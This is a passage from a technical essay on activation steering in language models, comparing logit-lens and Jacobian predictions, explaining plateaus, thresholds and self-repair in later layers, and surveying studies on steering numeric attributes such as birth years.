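Comparing concepts is harder because differences in task format can hide a relationship. Billa therefore wrote 25 concept families in a common format, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", about 22 items per answer, and the same kinds of template. Twenty-four families gave usable steering results in Gemma-2-2B, and 23 did in each of Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen. The rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91.

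A_lin describes the activations on ordinary prompts and doesn't involve d. The direct path depends on d, so Billa also applied the logit lens to d itself and read off the target token's score. In three models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. Some results from Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, are:

| Concept | Highest A_lin | Target's rank when the lens reads d | Length of d | Largest rise in the target's probability |
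|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 0.411 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| Singular or plural | 0.142 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| Odd or even | 0.265 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

The odd-or-even family is good evidence for the direct path. Its A_lin is higher than that of the solid-or-liquid family, but d barely points towards the target token, and steering has almost no effect.

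However, many families have both an A_lin and a steering effect near zero, which raises the correlations without showing that A_lin can distinguish weak effects from strong ones. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on only 9 to 14 families.

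Vector length is another possible explanation. The vectors for odd or even and for natural or artificial are short, so adding them hardly moves the activation. Across the ten families whose lengths Billa lists, the rank correlation between length and steering effect is about 0.68. Repeating the experiment with each vector scaled to the same fraction of the activation's length would separate the effects of length and alignment.

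### What a low A_lin means

Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the activation before it reaches the unembedding. The gap between this nonlinear probe's accuracy and the logit lens's accuracy (A_lin) was largest for geography, where the probe reached 100% and the logit lens 28%.

These two accuracies define three regimes. If even the nonlinear probe does badly, Billa concludes that the residual stream doesn't yet contain the concept, so no steering method can work. If the nonlinear probe does well but the logit lens does badly, the concept is present in a nonlinear form. A difference of means then fails, but other methods might succeed. If the logit lens does well, a difference of means works.

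A low A_lin shows only that one particular linear map, the unembedding, doesn't recover the answer. Another linear map might, so a logit lens failure isn't enough evidence to call the concept nonlinear. In the example above, the joy direction isn't readable with the logit lens, but a linear step in a later layer is enough to make it readable. Billa's own results also support this. Linear classifiers separated the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. The tuned lens, which can only apply a linear map and add a constant, raised the accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26% to 70%.

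The 100% is also hard to interpret because Gemma-2-2B itself answers only 60% of the geography prompts correctly. The probe had about 2.4 million trainable parameters, and Billa trained it on 80% of the prompts. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from what it learned about countries during training rather than from information the later layers would have used.

The 28% is also odd because it comes from layer 25, the last layer, where the logit lens performs the same steps as the model and should match its accuracy of 60%. Billa attributes low readings at the last layer partly to a mismatch in normalization. No mismatch should exist there, but accidentally applying the final normalization twice could create one. Steering towards the geography target at layer 25 had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22, the layer A_lin selects if the last layer is excluded.

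### Does the proposed explanation work?

Billa explains the correlations with an approximation. Write C for the final normalization followed by the unembedding. Then, the argument goes,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the effect of the push is C(d), which is what the logit lens gives when it reads d.

This approximation gets the size of the effect wrong because of the normalization. Under RMSNorm, C(d) stays the same if d becomes a hundred times shorter, so the approximation predicts the same effect for a tiny push as for a huge one. In the earlier example, the last activation has length 10, the target's logit is 2, and d has length 1, is at right angles to the activation, and satisfies w(t) · d = 4. The approximation predicts that adding d raises the logit from 2 to 6, but the actual result is 24/√101, or about 2.39. Dividing w(t) · d by the length of the last activation gives a predicted rise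 of 0.4, to 2.4, which is much closer.

C(d) can still put the tokens in roughly the right order, which is all that a rank correlation measures. But the approximation also leaves out R(α). In Gemma-2-2B, only three layers follow a push at layer 22, but twelve follow a push at layer 13, so ignoring them is less safe there.

Billa's results for the middle layers seem to conflict with most of the steering literature. When Billa pushed activations on prompts about London towards "Paris", a push at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", but a push at layer 13 left the continuations unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues, however, got their largest effects around layer 13 of 32, and Bigelow and colleagues successfully steered personas at layer 12 of 32.

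The choice of measurement may explain some of the difference. If a push raises a token's probability from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, the change rounds to zero, although the token's logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Billa's middle-layer pushes could therefore have moved the logits without visibly changing the probabilities. A plot of logit differences would show whether they did.

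The tasks also differ. Billa's have a single correct token, while refusal or sycophancy can begin with many different words, so a direction for such a behaviour has no single unembedding row to match. Billa also tested refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where steering worked from the middle layer onwards, but replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The separation of 0.988 at the middle layer is evidence that harmfulness can be decoded there, but it doesn't show that the direct path carries the steering effect.

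### Evidence for the indirect path

Trained steering vectors provide some of the clearest evidence that the later layers matter. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) examined vectors that were trained at different depths rather than computed as differences of means. In lower and middle layers, the vectors steered well even though projecting them through the unembedding showed no concentrated preference for particular tokens. In high layers, the preferences were sharper, but a fixed vector steered less well. If the direct path accounted for most of the effect, we would expect the vectors with sharper token preferences to steer better.

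*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared how trained vectors changed the final activation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pushes at most layers produced similar changes, but a push at the last layer produced a quite different one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the others. The later layers apparently turn many different pushes into similar final changes, which the direct path alone can't do.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that freezing the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%. It also found that this steering worked mainly through the content that attention moves, the feed-forward layers, and the unembedding.

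### Predictions that include the later layers

If both paths matter, the Jacobian should predict steering better than the logit lens, at least for small pushes. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used Jacobians more narrowly, to approximate how a model retrieves facts. For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they derived a separate linear map that could be used for different subjects. It takes the model's representation of a subject, such as "Miles Davis", to its representation of the answer, "trumpet".

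*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies the approximation to the whole path from an activation to the output. Its Jacobian lens averages the Jacobian over a thousand prompts and many positions, including an activation's effect on later tokens, and then applies the unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which the Jacobian is the identity matrix. In Anthropic's Claude models, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, where little computation remains. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens often gave interpretable words where the logit lens did not, though its readings were also noisy in about the first third of the network.

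The averaged Jacobian gives one vector v(t) for each token. Gurnee and colleagues used these vectors to find which part of an ordinary concept vector affects the model's answers. They computed each concept vector by recording the activation for "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split it into a part built from 16 token vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

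In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then changed the activation to swap its choice for another. They split this change into a part built from token vectors and a remainder, and rescaled the two to equal length. The token-vector part brought the new answer into the top five on 59% of trials, and the remainder did so on 5%. Pure token vectors succeeded on 88%. If difference-of-means directions have a similar makeup, two of them could be almost parallel and still produce very different logit curves, because only a small component would determine how the named token responds.

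Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran a larger test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, using 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 words, they took the activations about halfway through the network and pushed them along the word's Jacobian vector, v(t), by the typical length of an activation. In 18 of the models, the push ranked the word first among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when they pushed the activations about three quarters of the way through the network instead.

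Murphy and Brostow also predicted how a push towards one word would change the logits of other words. If the normalization's divisor stays fixed, a push towards "elephant" should change the logit of "dog" in proportion to the dot product of the two words' Jacobian vectors. After they removed shifts common to all candidate words in a push or to all pushes for a candidate word, the predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70. Shuffling the words reduced the correlation to between 0.01 and 0.04.

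This is strong evidence that first derivatives remain informative far beyond tiny pushes, since a push equal in length to the activation can turn it by 45 degrees. It is weaker evidence for a linear readout, because the test used only one strength and a rank correlation ignores the sizes of the logit changes. The directions also came from the Jacobian, so the high success rate doesn't carry over to directions computed as differences of means.

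*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares four directions for pushing activations towards "cat" in a GLM language model connected to an image encoder. The pushes were applied at the image positions of a picture of a dog, and each was a fifth as long as the local activation. The Jacobian direction put "cat" ahead of "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases. The unembedding row for "cat", the difference of means between the two classes and a random direction each succeeded in at most one. The model answers at a later position, so there is no direct path from the pushed image positions to the answer, and there was no reason to expect the unembedding row to work.

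The same pushes largely failed in three Qwen3 models, where they changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength. Qwen3-8B also gave the weak result in Murphy and Brostow's middle-layer test. An averaged Jacobian may be a poor guide in these models if their Jacobians vary a lot between prompts, but neither study establishes that this explains the results.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit lens as having little use for interventions and contrasts it with the Jacobian lens, whose vectors can steer a model. Billa's results suggest the narrower conclusion that the logit lens can help to choose late layers and single-token targets, where the direct path is short and matters most. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is more cautious about first-order predictions in general. It uses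 them only to decide which measurements might forecast side effects, and relies on experiments to determine which ones do.

### Setting the strength by the largest logit shift

The direct part is useful in practice even on its own, because it varies between concepts. A coefficient that barely affects one concept's tokens may overwhelm the prompt for another. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) correct for this in Steerling-8B, which learns an explicit direction for each labelled concept during training. The model fills in masked tokens instead of predicting only the next one, but it also uses a matrix to turn activations into logits.

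To steer towards a concept, they rescale its direction to length 1, giving e, and choose the strength

γ = τ / max over t of (w(t) · e)

Here w(t) is the token's row in the output matrix, and τ is a target shift that is the same for all concepts. If one concept raises its most responsive token by 0.5 logits per unit of strength and another raises its own by 2, a target shift of 10 logits gives strengths of 20 and 5, respectively.

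The calculation covers only the direct effect of a single push, but Madsen and colleagues add γe at every masked position and at every layer from a chosen one onwards. With eight such layers, the residual stream alone would carry 8γe towards the output, in addition to the later layers' responses. The target τ therefore gives concepts a common scale, but researchers shouldn't expect the measured logit shift to equal it. Two concepts with the same peak can also differ in their total effect, because one may raise one token's logit while the other raises fifty almost equally.

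Subtracting e to steer away from a concept lowers the logits of tokens that align with e but raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, simple subtraction promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the subtraction with a separate correction that lowers only the aligned tokens' logits. If the correction grows with the strength of the push, an aligned token's logit will change faster on the negative side of a sweep than on the positive side. The resulting kink at zero would be an effect of the steering method, not evidence of how the later layers process the concept.

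## Plateaus, thresholds and reversals produced by later layers

The later layers' contribution R(α) need not grow in proportion to α. If it doesn't, the raw logit can level off, jump or reverse direction, even when the divisor in the final normalization stays constant.

### One neuron can turn a line around

Suppose that the direct path raises the target's logit by 1 for each unit of α. A neuron in a later feed-forward layer is off at first and switches on at α = 4. Beyond that point its activation grows by 1 per unit of α, and each unit of activation lowers the target's logit by 1.5. Counting from its value at α = 0, the logit is

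α − 1.5 · max(0, α − 4)

Suppose a push of size α directly raises a logit by 1 per unit, and a later-layer neuron that activates at α = 4 lowers it by 1.5 per unit from there. The logit climbs to 4, then falls by 0.5 per unit and returns to 0 at α = 12. If the neuron instead raises the logit by 1.5 per unit, the slope increases from 1 to 2.5 at α = 4.

| α | Direct path alone | Neuron lowers the logit | Neuron raises the logit |
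|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

The target logit can stay completely flat at first because of a neuron that is already on. If the direct path raises the logit by 1 per unit of α and the push lowers the neuron's contribution to it by the same amount, the two effects cancel until the neuron switches off, and then the logit begins to rise.

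The position of the bend depends on the prompt. Write k for the neuron's input weights and c for its constant, and ignore the layer's own normalization. The neuron's input is then k · h + c + α (k · d), which reaches zero at

α = −(k · h + c) / (k · d)

Two prompts can therefore have the same slope at first and bend at different values of α. In real models the bend is usually rounded, because most use activation functions smoother than the ReLU. The fall in the example also couldn't continue forever, because R(α) stays bounded.

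Attention can also make the logit respond nonlinearly. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions, and the weights come from a softmax over scores. Suppose a head can draw on two earlier positions. One would raise the target's logit by 6 if it had all the weight, and the other would leave the logit unchanged. If the first position's score starts 4 below the second's and gains 1 on it per unit of α, the first position's weight follows the same S-curve as the probability in the earlier two-token example. The head adds 0.1 to the target's logit at α = 0, 3 at α = 4 and 5.9 at α = 8. With three positions, the weight of one can rise and then fall, as a token's probability can when the logits are linear, but here the logit itself rises and falls too.

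### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Pushing activations near the start of the network often has little effect on the output at first, then changes it abruptly. Stefan Heimersheim described this in GPT-2 Small in *Interim research report* (2024). He rotated the activation after the first layer at the last position towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when he started from random vectors instead of activations from real text.

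He measured the change mainly with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

Σ p(t, α) log( p(t, α) / p(t, 0) )

KL divergence exaggerates plateaus. Under a linear readout, it is approximately ½ α² times the variance of the token slopes when α is small, so it always starts flat. In the earlier two-token example, where the logit difference is exactly −4 + α, the KL divergence is 0, 0.13, 1.32, 3.18 and 3.86 at α = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which looks like a threshold even though the logits are linear. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found the same artefact in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, where the KL curve resembled a step even when they pushed the activation just before the unembedding. They therefore relied on the distance between the original and pushed runs' activations after the last layer, which grows linearly if the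 later layers respond linearly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, also used this distance. They took two prompts and recorded their activations, A and B, after the first layer at the last position. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the distance grew almost in a straight line.

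The flat areas are called stable regions. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger models had sharper boundaries. The boundaries also sharpened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight curves. For the three dissimilar pairs examined, the logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next tokens jumped in much the same way as the distance did, so for those pairs the threshold was already present before the softmax.

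A boundary is not usually the point where a single neuron switches on or off. In Qwen2-0.5B, each feed-forward neuron has a gate whose sign roughly indicates whether it is on. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign between the two ends of each sweep, although the output typically jumped only once. Most of these changes must therefore cancel out or have little effect on the output.

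### How layers sharpen a boundary

*Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post by Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim, traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the push and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

A simple calculation shows how mild bends can accumulate. Suppose that a layer receives a point a fraction x of the way from A to B and moves it to the fraction 3x² − 2x³, which is closer to the nearer end. Four such layers have this effect:

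| Fraction at the start | After one layer | After four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

After one layer, the curve is only slightly bent. After four, the middle tenth of the sweep produces nearly half of the total change.

To find out which parts of the layers produced the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs at their average over the sweep. Freezing attention made little difference, but freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. More neurons switched on or off per unit of distance near the boundary than elsewhere, as expected if many small thresholds combine into a large one. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves, so plateaus don't require normalization. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2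 Large and could have learned to replace whatever LayerNorm contributed.

### Which pushes leave a plateau soonest

The jump comes sooner along some directions than others. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations after the first layer of GPT-2 Small toward four kinds of target, in steps of length 0.5 (a typical activation has length 56). Two kinds were artificial activations built from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

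| Target of the push | Average step at which the output changed fastest |
|---|---|
| Activation from another real text | 41 |
| Artificial activation that matches how the directions in a real one relate to each other | 43 |
| Artificial activation that matches only how often each direction is active | 50 |
| Random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52 |

Pushes towards real activations left the plateau soonest, after a distance of about 20, or over a third of the activation's length. Even on the plateau, the resulting distance rose linearly, at a rate that varied from push to push. A short sweep that ends before a large jump can therefore look perfectly linear.

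Heimersheim reported a similar difference between real and random targets in his first experiments. He later noted that he was less confident in this result, because follow-up work had found that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a stricter baseline and asked a narrower question: does a push along a single candidate feature act sooner than a push along a mixture of two? Their directions were mainly differences of means for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth and various languages. They rotated the activation a through an angle θ without changing its length:

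a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · e

Here e is the part of the attribute direction at right angles to a, rescaled to length 1. They rotated at layer 2 and measured the distance from the unpushed activation at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' largest responses.

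If θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions, and a mixture contains them in the proportions cos φ and sin φ, their model for the mixture's angle θ is

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

With p = 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction once each direction is rescaled for its sensitivity. With a larger p, the mixture needs a larger rotation. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for differences of means, with a median of 2.30. For random directions, p was 2.03, and for the strictest baseline, which averaged differences between randomly paired activations, it was 2.05. The medians for differences of means were also above 2 in five other models and when the researchers pushed at layers 5, 10 or 20.

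The values of p are consistently above 2, but the effect is small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin θ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin θ₁, where θ is the angle required for the mixture and θ₁ is the angle required for either direction alone. At p = 2.3, sin θ has to be about 5% larger than sin θ₁. If the two directions had fully independent thresholds, it would have to be 41% larger.

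The result also held when the KL divergence between next-token predictions was used instead of the distance between activations. This check is less informative about the later layers, because the softmax alone can raise p above 2. If each direction raises the logit of a different unlikely token, neither token affects the prediction much until its logit is close to the most likely token's. Splitting the push between the two directions therefore delays the change, even when every logit changes linearly with the push. Measuring the distance between activations avoids this problem, but it doesn't track the logit of any particular token.

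### Error correction or separation of inputs

Plateaus may occur because later layers correct errors. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so an active feature slightly activates others that should be off. Theoretical work predicts that a network computing with such features must suppress this interference while preserving the real signals. Later layers would then also suppress small pushes, until the pushes became large enough to resemble a feature.

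Plateaus may also be a by-product of learning to tell inputs apart. Many slightly different texts call for the same prediction, so a model that predicts well has to ignore most slight differences. Where two kinds of text call for different predictions, the output must change somewhere between them. A commenter on Heimersheim's report argued that correct behaviour and linearly represented features would be enough to produce his results, without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind he had set out to test.

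Heimersheim co-authored all the plateau studies described so far, but a separate group led by the company Goodfire has found more evidence. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models along circles, keeping each activation's length constant. They found a narrow barrier between pairs of activations from real text, where several layers together greatly stretched the distances between neighbouring points. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually had no such barrier between them. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model, which means that a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair at least 94% of the time.

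They favour error correction, partly because the growth rates of artificial activations gradually approached those of real ones as they passed through the layers. Artificial activations often shrank at first, whereas real ones usually grow slightly at each layer. This fits the idea that later layers pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones, but it doesn't show that they restore the information a push has disturbed, because an activation could return to a normal growth rate in the wrong region of activation space.

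The sharpening with training and the straight curves for similar prompts fit the separation account well. Error correction predicted the preference for pure directions, but separation could also produce it if a pure direction leads more directly than a mixture to a different kind of text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list general robustness as an alternative, and when they searched for directions with a high p in early attempts to discover features, they also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. The evidence is not yet enough to choose between the two accounts. Under either one, a flat start to a logit curve can mean that the push has not reached a boundary, so it isn't evidence that the model fails to represent the attribute.

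Thresholds can also occur along ordinary steering directions. Finlayson and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for refusal in the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct and found two stable regions along it, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from compliant answers. Pushing the activation at a single token position into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. In steering from English to Chinese, setting the strength for each activation so that the activation landed in the Chinese region produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength.

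### Why pushes in the middle can still give straight lines

These thresholds seem hard to reconcile with the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, in which a push at layer 12 of 32 changed the log-odds linearly over a wide range. One difference is that a push at layer 12 passes through fewer layers. When Janiak and colleagues moved their sweep from layer 1 to layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, the curves became smoother. But a clear jump remained, and 20 layers follow layer 12, so depth is probably not the whole explanation.

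The sweep from A to B also changes more than a persona vector does. It replaces the whole activation at the last position, including the information about which token is there, which matters a great deal after the first layer. In Qwen2-0.5B, the prompt pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. Many of the boundaries may therefore separate one last token from another. A persona vector shifts one attribute and leaves the last token and the question unchanged, so it need not cross any such boundary.

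The measurements also differ. The distance between final activations reflects changes in every direction, whereas the persona experiments tracked the logit difference between two answers that the question had already made likely. A push can suddenly change the logits of many unrelated tokens while the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" changes smoothly. The persona curves also average over many prompts, which can hide thresholds on single prompts. A direct comparison would push the same prompts along the same direction at several layers and record the same logit difference each time.

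### Components that offset the push

Later layers can also change the slope of the logit response while keeping it linear. Researchers know this mainly from ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's output and measure the effect. The logit often changes less than expected because later components compensate, which is called self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads with the outputs from unrelated texts. They defined self-repair as

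(change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. Self-repair appeared in many later layers across several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

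A later neuron or layer may normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If the earlier component adds x to a logit and the later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the earlier component also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Likewise, if steering adds 1 logit per unit of α through the direct path and later components subtract 0.7, the measured slope is 0.3. A small slope can therefore result from a strong direct effect and an almost equally strong opposing response.

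Besides removal, Rushing and Nanda tested adding a scaled-up copy of a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium the reduction was proportional to the amount added.

Self-repair may not have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it comes from components that always oppose a signal, rather than from backups that activate only when something fails. They studied four chat models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between their normal activation and their activation on the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

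Of the 81 units, 68 had contributions with a reliable slope; 52 of these opposed the changed signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This shows a smooth, roughly proportional response within the normal range, though other gentle curves could fit as well. The result also covers only units that the researchers chose because their outputs raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity.

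The two studies give different estimates of the final normalization's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimated, as a rough guide, that it could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. The difference in interventions can explain this. Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually shortens the last activation, so the normalization enlarges the remaining logits. Setting a neuron to its value on the opposite statement need not shorten the activation.

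Proportional opposition lowers the slope and leaves the curve straight, but the opposition can reach a limit. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses levelled off beyond the normal range. If the same happened during a steering sweep, a net slope of 0.3 would steepen towards 1 once the −0.7 response stopped growing, and the curve would seem to have a threshold where something had switched on. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar limit when it removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The heads that suppress already-predicted tokens weakened until, by the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained.

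Some compensation may still occur only after a failure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports components that become causally important only when the main circuit for a task is removed. Ahmad and colleagues point out that opposition that was always present could look the same in an experiment that compares only the intact and damaged models. A backup that does switch on would bend the curve at the point where the main signal became too weak, and locating that bend requires intermediate settings as well as the two extremes.

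## Attributes with many values, such as numbers and dates

The word "happy" can keep expressing joy however far a sweep goes, but each year of birth needs different text. If an attribute is a quantity, pushing towards higher values should make each value's token rise to first place and then lose it to the next value's token. Under a linear readout, a single token can rise and fall this way, as "happy" did earlier, and so can a whole series of tokens in turn.

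### Straight lines that take turns

Suppose that the token for the number k has the logit

z(k, α) = kα − k²/2

For any given k, this is a straight line in α, with slope k and baseline −k²/2. Here are the logits for the numbers from 0 to 4:

| α | Logits of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Leader | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −0.5, −2, −4.5, −8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, −1.5, −4 | 1 | 0.26 |
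| 2 | 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5, 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

Rewriting the formula shows why the leader is always the number nearest to α:

kα − k²/2 = α²/2 − (α − k)²/2

The first term on the right is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranks or probabilities. The second is largest when k is closest to α. With a long enough list of numbers, the probabilities form a bell curve centred on α, and the push shifts the curve without changing its width.

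Each number in the example leads in turn because larger numbers have larger slopes and the baselines fall by increasing amounts. With evenly spaced slopes, a number leads at some point only if its baseline is above the average of its two neighbours' baselines. With uneven slopes, the average must be weighted, as it was for "happy" and its two rivals. The baseline of 2 is −2, and its neighbours' average is −2.5. If we lower the baseline of 2 to −3, the lead passes directly from 1 to 3 at α = 2, and 2 never leads, although its probability still peaks there at 0.20.

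A number's baseline can also be unusually high, perhaps because the number is common in the training data. If we raise the baseline for the number 2 to −1.2, then 2 leads from α = 0.7 to 3.3, while 1 and 3 each lead for only 0.2 units of α. If we recorded only the leading number during a sweep, we would see a long plateau with sudden jumps at either end, even though every logit changes linearly with α.

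Without added constants, the readout vectors have to lie on a curve to produce the falling baselines. If they lay along a straight line, every number between the smallest and the largest would fall inside the convex hull of the others, so it could never have the highest logit alone. The vectors (k, −k²/2), which lie on a parabola, give the logits in the table when the activation is (α, 1), so a push in a straight line can make each value the top prediction in order.

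### Moving a philosopher's year of birth

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, ran an early test of such pushes on facts a model had learned. They asked Llama 2 models for numeric facts about well-known people and places, such as birth years, populations and latitudes. For each of 1,000 entities per property, they recorded the model's answer and the activation at the end of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the network.

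They used partial least squares regression instead of a difference of means because a quantity doesn't divide texts into two groups. This method finds directions along which the activations vary together with the answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties, but only 0.43 for the sixth, elevation.

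They then moved the activations of 100 other entities along one direction at a time, in 80 steps that covered the range found in ordinary activations. They applied each push at five neighbouring layers and up to four token positions, partly to counteract self-repair. These are some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, and for the German town of Zittau, with α rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

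| α | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 | not listed |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Heinzerling and Inui measured how consistently the answer moved in one direction using the Spearman rank correlation between α and the answer, which can be near 1 even when the steps are very uneven. It was 0.98 both for Popper's fifth direction and for Zittau, where the predicted population jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first positive step. Averaged over entities, the correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so an answer that always moves one way would fit it poorly.

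Heinzerling and Inui take the jumps and plateaus as a sign that the representation is monotonic but not linear. The jumps alone don't show this, since uneven baselines can produce them under a linear readout. The answers along Popper's first direction are better evidence. As α fell from −0.3 to −0.4, the answer changed from 1883 to 1619, and at −0.8 it changed to 1888. Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the digit after the initial "1" changed from "8" to "6" and back to "8". If logits were linear in α, those of two tokens would cross at most once, and the model's final RMSNorm doesn't change that. If the model always chose the highest-scoring digit, its response along this direction was therefore nonlinear, at least on this prompt.

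The pushes also changed answers about other properties. Moving an activation along a birth-year direction changed the death year the model gave, with an average correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but the side effects were widespread. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58, though the first is hard to reconcile with the lower values for longitude and population. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general small-to-large scale that later processing turns into years, metres or inhabitants. A rise in the birth year the model gives is therefore weak evidence that a direction is specific to birth years.

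### When each number is a single token

Changes in the logits are hard to see when an answer spans several tokens. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, avoided this problem by using Llama-3.2-1B, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They gave it long lists of numbers sampled from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-token probabilities closely matched the distribution, so the distribution's mean and spread could serve as the attribute's values.

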